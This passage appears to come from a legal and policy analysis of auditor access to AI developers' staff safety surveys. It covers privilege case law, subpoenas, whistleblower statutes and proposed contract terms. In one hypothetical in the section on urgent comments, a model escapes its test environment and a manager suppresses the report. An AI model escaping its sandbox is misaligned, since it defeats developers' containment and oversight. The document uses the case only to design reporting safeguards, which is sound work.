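The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug company Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a questionnaire to all the company's foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other people. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded the answers, Upjohn refused, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice.

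A lower court had ruled that only the senior managers who would act on the advice counted as the client. The Supreme Court disagreed, because junior employees often have the facts that the lawyers need. It held that the answers were privileged and relied on several features of the questionnaire:

- Employees were writing to the company's lawyers, on their superiors' instructions, so that the company could get legal advice.
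- The questions concerned their own work.
- They knew the purpose, since the covering letter identified Thomas as general counsel and mentioned possibly illegal payments.
- The company told them to treat the matter as highly confidential, and it kept the answers confidential itself.

The privilege covered what employees wrote to Thomas, but not the facts they described. The IRS could still question the employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

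In *Deel v. Bank of America* (2005), a bank tried to use the same protection and failed. Fearing lawsuits over unpaid overtime, it sent employees a questionnaire that its lawyers had helped develop about their job duties. But in its notice to employees, the bank described a routine review of job titles and pay, said that business leaders would look at the results, and didn't mention confidentiality. Judge Turk ordered the bank to hand over the completed questionnaires. The emails about drafting the questions stayed privileged, as did spreadsheets in which the lawyers had added their conclusions.

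Most staff surveys look more like the bank's than Upjohn's, because the purpose stated in the invitation is to improve the workplace. To have a good claim to privilege, an AI developer would have to tell staff that its lawyers were collecting their answers in order to give the company legal advice. An engineer who reads that might reasonably think the survey exists to protect the company from people like her. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's whistleblowing channels had a similar problem in late 2025, because they ran through the legal team that would also have to defend the company.

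### Showing the answers to an auditor

An auditor's own papers have much less protection than a lawyer's. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the IRS was investigating the oil company Amerada Hess and demanded the papers in which the company's auditor had assessed how much extra tax the company might owe. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ordered the auditor to produce them. The court reasoned that a lawyer's job is to present the client's case in the best light, whereas an independent auditor is a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors.

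The court didn't expect companies to respond by hiding information from their auditors. If management restricts an auditor's work, the auditor has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and no responsible company would risk that. This reasoning is less reassuring for AI developers, because the White House accord is voluntary and nobody can yet penalise a company for a qualified opinion on its safety culture.

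In a later case, Dow Chemical was in a tax dispute with the government and had given its auditor, Deloitte, an internal memo and a tax opinion by outside lawyers. Deloitte had said it couldn't give a clean opinion on Dow's accounts without them. The government accepted that both were "work product", meaning material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, but argued that Dow had given up work-product protection by showing them to Deloitte.

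The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Deloitte LLP* (2010) rejected that argument. Voluntarily showing a document to an outsider ends attorney-client privilege, which depends on secrecy between client and lawyer. Work-product protection exists to stop opponents from reading each other's preparations for litigation, so a company loses it only by disclosing the document to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on to one. The court thought Deloitte was neither an opponent of Dow nor likely to pass the documents to one. A third document, Deloitte's own memo of a meeting with Dow's lawyers, might also have contained work product, so the court sent it back for a judge to read.

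The table applies these rulings to a staff survey.

| Material | Before an auditor reads it | After an auditor reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that staff gave to company lawyers, as at Upjohn | Attorney-client privilege | The company probably loses the privilege |
| A lawyer's analysis of the answers, written because of an expected lawsuit | Privilege and work-product protection | Work-product protection can survive if the auditor has to keep the analysis secret |
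| Answers to a routine annual survey | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| The auditor's own notes | Does not apply | Little protection, except perhaps for passages that record the lawyers' analysis |

A developer would struggle to claim that the survey itself was work product. In a 2009 case that the D.C. Circuit discussed in its Deloitte ruling, another appeals court refused to protect papers that the company Textron had prepared in the ordinary course of business to support its accounts and their audit. A survey run to satisfy an auditor would be in much the same position. The Deloitte ruling also doesn't bind other appeals courts. Most of the lower courts that had considered the question before 2010 reached the same conclusion, but at least two did not.

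Lawyers therefore advise companies to manage disclosures to auditors carefully. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2025) gave this advice in response to an October 2025 ruling in which the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld both protections for an internal investigation at the company FirstEnergy. Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025) also recommends refusing to disclose certain information. A general counsel who followed this advice would probably offer the auditor of a lawyer-run survey only a summary.

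A developer can avoid much of the conflict by running the survey openly as safety work and asking its lawyers for a separate, privileged analysis of the results. The Bank of America ruling suggests that courts would accept this separation. However, an opponent in a lawsuit might get the survey answers. Some companies would rather not ask the questions than create that evidence, so they may be willing to run only a privileged survey. Such a survey could still help managers fix problems, but the company shouldn't cite the results to an auditor who can't check them.

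### Surveys that judges have ordered companies to produce

Opponents in lawsuits sometimes ask for staff surveys. In *Johnson v. United Parcel Service, Inc* (2002), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, an employee alleging discrimination requested the results of the company's annual survey. UPS claimed a "self-critical analysis privilege", which some judges had accepted as a way to encourage organisations to examine their own failings. The judge refused to recognise the privilege and saw no real difference between what employees write in a survey and what they say in an interview. He ordered UPS to produce the percentages and the employees' written comments.

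That order covered only the centre where the employee had worked, one of 35 in the district. It excluded the action plans managers drew up from the results, because the employee conceded that those were privileged. California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, rejects the self-critical analysis privilege, according to LexPlug's *Cloud v. Superior Court*, a summary of a 1996 appeal ruling. Under the California Evidence Code's *California § 911* (1965), nobody can refuse to produce a document unless a statute allows it.

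Using a vendor doesn't keep survey answers out of court. Akasha Farber, a former employee of Apeel Technology, sued the company over unpaid wages and retaliation, and demanded its staff surveys from Culture Amp, the vendor that ran them. Apeel asked the court to block the demand. In a tentative ruling, Small (2024), a judge in Los Angeles, refused because the surveys might show that other employees had the same complaints. He thought Apeel's privacy concerns were overstated, since the surveys were anonymous and Farber had agreed to accept only the anonymised results that Culture Amp had already given Apeel.

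Farber's concession limited her to what the employer, Apeel, had received. If Apeel had received only averages, she would have got only averages. This is another reason for a developer to keep individual answers away from HR.

Courts can order companies to reveal names too. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that the employer-review site Glassdoor identify anonymous users to a grand jury. The order covered eight people and arose from a wire fraud case (Smith, *Court Orders Glassdoor to Reveal Reviewers' Identities*, 2017). The judges found that it would violate the users' free speech rights only if the government was acting in bad faith, according to Reed Smith's *Ninth Circuit affirms grand jury subpoena for identity of Glassdoor users* (2017).

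In a case against Tyson Foods, a federal court in Oklahoma held that survey respondents' identities were confidential, according to the Insights Association's *Federal Court Upholds Respondent Confidentiality*. But FindLaw's *Countering the Excessive Subpoena for Scholarly Research* warns that researchers have no absolute privilege for their data. Respondents' identities are reliably protected only if the key linking codes to names doesn't exist when a subpoena arrives. The custodian should delete the key on a date fixed in advance, because deleting it after a subpoena could be a crime.

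### Confidentiality agreements and whistleblower law

Courts can order a company to hand over survey answers, but confidentiality agreements may stop staff from giving them. The laws that limit these agreements mostly protect people who report to the government, rather than to an auditor.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important of these laws for most AI developers' staff. The section protects employees who report violations of the law, either to a government agency or inside the company, and forbids employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports. It may not protect an engineer who tells an outside auditor that a monitoring system is weak, because a weak monitor may be legal and the auditor is neither a government agency nor clearly part of the company.

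SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, covers some dangers that break no other law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it protects safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Transformer reports that it also defines "employee" more narrowly than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 imposes transparency requirements on developers, so section 1102.5 should protect an employee who reports a violation of them.

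Federal law adds two narrow protections. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule prohibits confidentiality agreements that restrict staff from reporting securities violations to the SEC. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither protects an engineer who describes a secret training method in a comment on an auditor's survey.

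The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors, such as the 300 at the invented company. Both proposals were still pending in August.

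In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Transformer reports that the AI Act has specific protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, and that the EU launched a secure reporting tool in November 2025. Breaking a promise in the voluntary Code of Practice isn't necessarily a breach of the Act, so a report that a company skipped its staff survey might not be protected.

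The company can close these gaps itself, since it can waive its own confidentiality agreements. A short statement from its general counsel, attached to the survey invitation, could promise that:

- staff may answer every question and discuss their answers with the auditor;
- the company will not sue or dismiss anyone for doing so, or withhold their equity;
- the same applies to contractors, whose agencies have agreed to it;
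- people with technical details to report should use the secure channel, and the waiver covers what they report there.

The statement should also describe the audit as an approved procedure, so that nobody can accuse a respondent of mishandling information, as OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed.

Judges sometimes override confidentiality agreements. A federal court in Minnesota stopped a school from enforcing its agreements against employees who gave information for a lawsuit, according to Fisher Phillips' *ACLU Successfully Argues Confidentiality Agreements Must Yield to Litigation Discovery*. But an engineer deciding whether to answer a survey needs to know her legal position beforehand.

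### Three levels of access

No AI developer or auditor appears to have published terms for access to staff survey responses. The draft below assumes that an outside vendor hosts the company's own survey at the first two levels and that the auditor controls the survey at the third. The time periods are suggestions.

| Term | Level 1: recomputed aggregates | Level 2: coded rows in a secure room | Level 3: coded rows held by the auditor |
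|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor gets | Tables from a script that the vendor runs on the full file | Sight of every row and comment, on a computer with no internet access | The full coded file |
| Who holds the key | The vendor | The vendor | A survey firm that the auditor hires, or nobody if staff used sealed codes |
| Ban on re-identification | The auditor may not request tables that isolate one person | As in level 1, with no phones or staff lists in the room | The auditor may not match rows with staff lists, interview notes or other clients' files |
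| Retention and deletion | The vendor deletes the rows a year after the audit report | As in level 1, and the auditor keeps only tables and notes without codes | The auditor and the survey firm delete the rows a year after the report and confirm it in writing |
| Log | Every script and its output | Every session, and everything the auditor takes out | Everyone at the audit firm who opens the file |
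| What the auditor may publish | Its conclusion and the tables | The same, plus the themes of the comments | The same as level 2 |
| Who watches for urgent comments | The vendor, daily | The vendor, daily, until the auditor has read them all | The auditor, daily |

At every level, the contract should ban the company from asking for the key linking responses to respondents, because a vendor may otherwise identify a respondent at the employer's request, as Microsoft's terms for Glint show. Whoever holds the key should keep it until the auditor has read or received all the urgent comments, in case someone needs to message a respondent, and then delete it.

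The log of which rows the auditor opened would show managers which teams had attracted suspicion. Internal audit should therefore keep the log and let managers see it only after the auditor has reported.

METR accepted a veto over publication when it reviewed Anthropic's survey evidence, and now wants companies to have only a right to redact. The contract could give the company 14 days to correct factual errors and to remove security details or anything that identifies a respondent. The auditor would mark each removal in its report. If the company restricted the auditor's access, the auditor would have to say so in its conclusion, as the Supreme Court described in the Arthur Young case.

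Anyone who receives a subpoena for the raw responses should tell the company at once, refuse to hand them over voluntarily, and give the company time to object. Deloitte did this for Dow, and the D.C. Circuit counted it in Dow's favour. If the court still orders disclosure, the holder should first offer summary tables, then coded responses without comments.

The same judgment explains why the confidentiality clause has to be firm. A promise of secrecy "to the extent possible" had failed in an earlier case, as had a promise only to warn the company before releasing documents. The court also relied on accountants' professional duty of confidentiality. An AI evaluation firm may not have such a duty, so its contract has to impose one.

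### If an answer reveals a danger or a crime

Suppose an engineer writes in the comment box that a model has found a way out of its test environment and that her manager told her not to report it. At level 1 the auditor would see this only if the vendor passed it on, and at level 2 the auditor might not read it for weeks. This is why the table includes a daily reading of the comments while the survey is open, using a written list of what counts as urgent.

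The vendor would send the comment, without its code, to the auditor and the chair of the independent board committee at the same time. After that, the auditor would:

1. Ask the company's security team to check the danger immediately, unless the comment accuses that team. The auditor would describe the problem in its own words, because an engineer's phrasing can identify her.
2. Ask whoever holds the key to forward a message offering the engineer a private conversation. With sealed codes, the auditor would have to send the offer to everyone.
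3. Tell the relevant public authority if the company hasn't acted within 24 hours, or straight away if lives are at risk.

A past crime is less urgent, and an anonymous accusation may be false, so the auditor could give the board committee 30 days to have outside lawyers investigate, and report the accusation to the authorities if the committee doesn't. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has rules on reporting illegal acts, but they apply to auditors of listed American companies' accounts, and an audit of an AI developer's safety culture falls outside them. The contract therefore has to create the duty to report and exempt these reports from the confidentiality clause.

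That exemption need not undermine the secrecy that protects work product. In the Deloitte case, the government argued that a company could never trust an auditor with public reporting duties to keep its legal papers secret. The court answered that an auditor can meet those duties without revealing everything it reads. An AI developer's contract could similarly require the auditor to report the escaped model, but not the lawyers' view of the company's liability for it.

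### What each level would support, and its cost

**Level 1** is enough to test a published percentage. At the invented company, the auditor could watch the vendor run a script that checks the fingerprint, the log and the effect of the 30 deletions. The auditor could then report that the 80% was accurate under the written rules, but couldn't judge whether the 30 deleted rows were really duplicates or learn why 126 people weren't comfortable. The invitation could truthfully say that the auditor would see only totals, apart from urgent comments, so the audit should reduce candour only slightly. The security risk would hardly change, because the rows would stay where they were.

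**Level 2** lets the auditor follow up what it finds. It could inspect the 30 deletions, see whether the nervous staff in model training were mostly new, and read what they wrote. If half of the 630 respondents left a comment and each took a minute to read, reading them all would take just over five hours. The auditor could then report whether the headline result hid a frightened group. The invitation would have to tell staff that an outsider will read individual answers, and nobody has measured how much that would put them off. The security risk is modest, provided that someone checks the auditor's notes for technical details before the notes leave the room. That person shouldn't work for the managers whom staff are describing.

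Under **Level 3**, an auditor that collected the answers can say that nobody at the company could have changed them. Until it deleted the rows, it could also rerun its analysis if the company disputed the result, and check next year's figures against this year's. But the developer has to trust the security of another firm's computers, and a plaintiff could subpoena the auditor as well as the developer. Staff might answer more or less candidly, because they may trust the auditor more than HR but worry about how long it keeps their answers.

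If the company ran the survey itself, giving the auditor a copy adds much less. The auditor still couldn't vouch for how the company collected the answers, and could have learned nearly everything else by working in the secure room.
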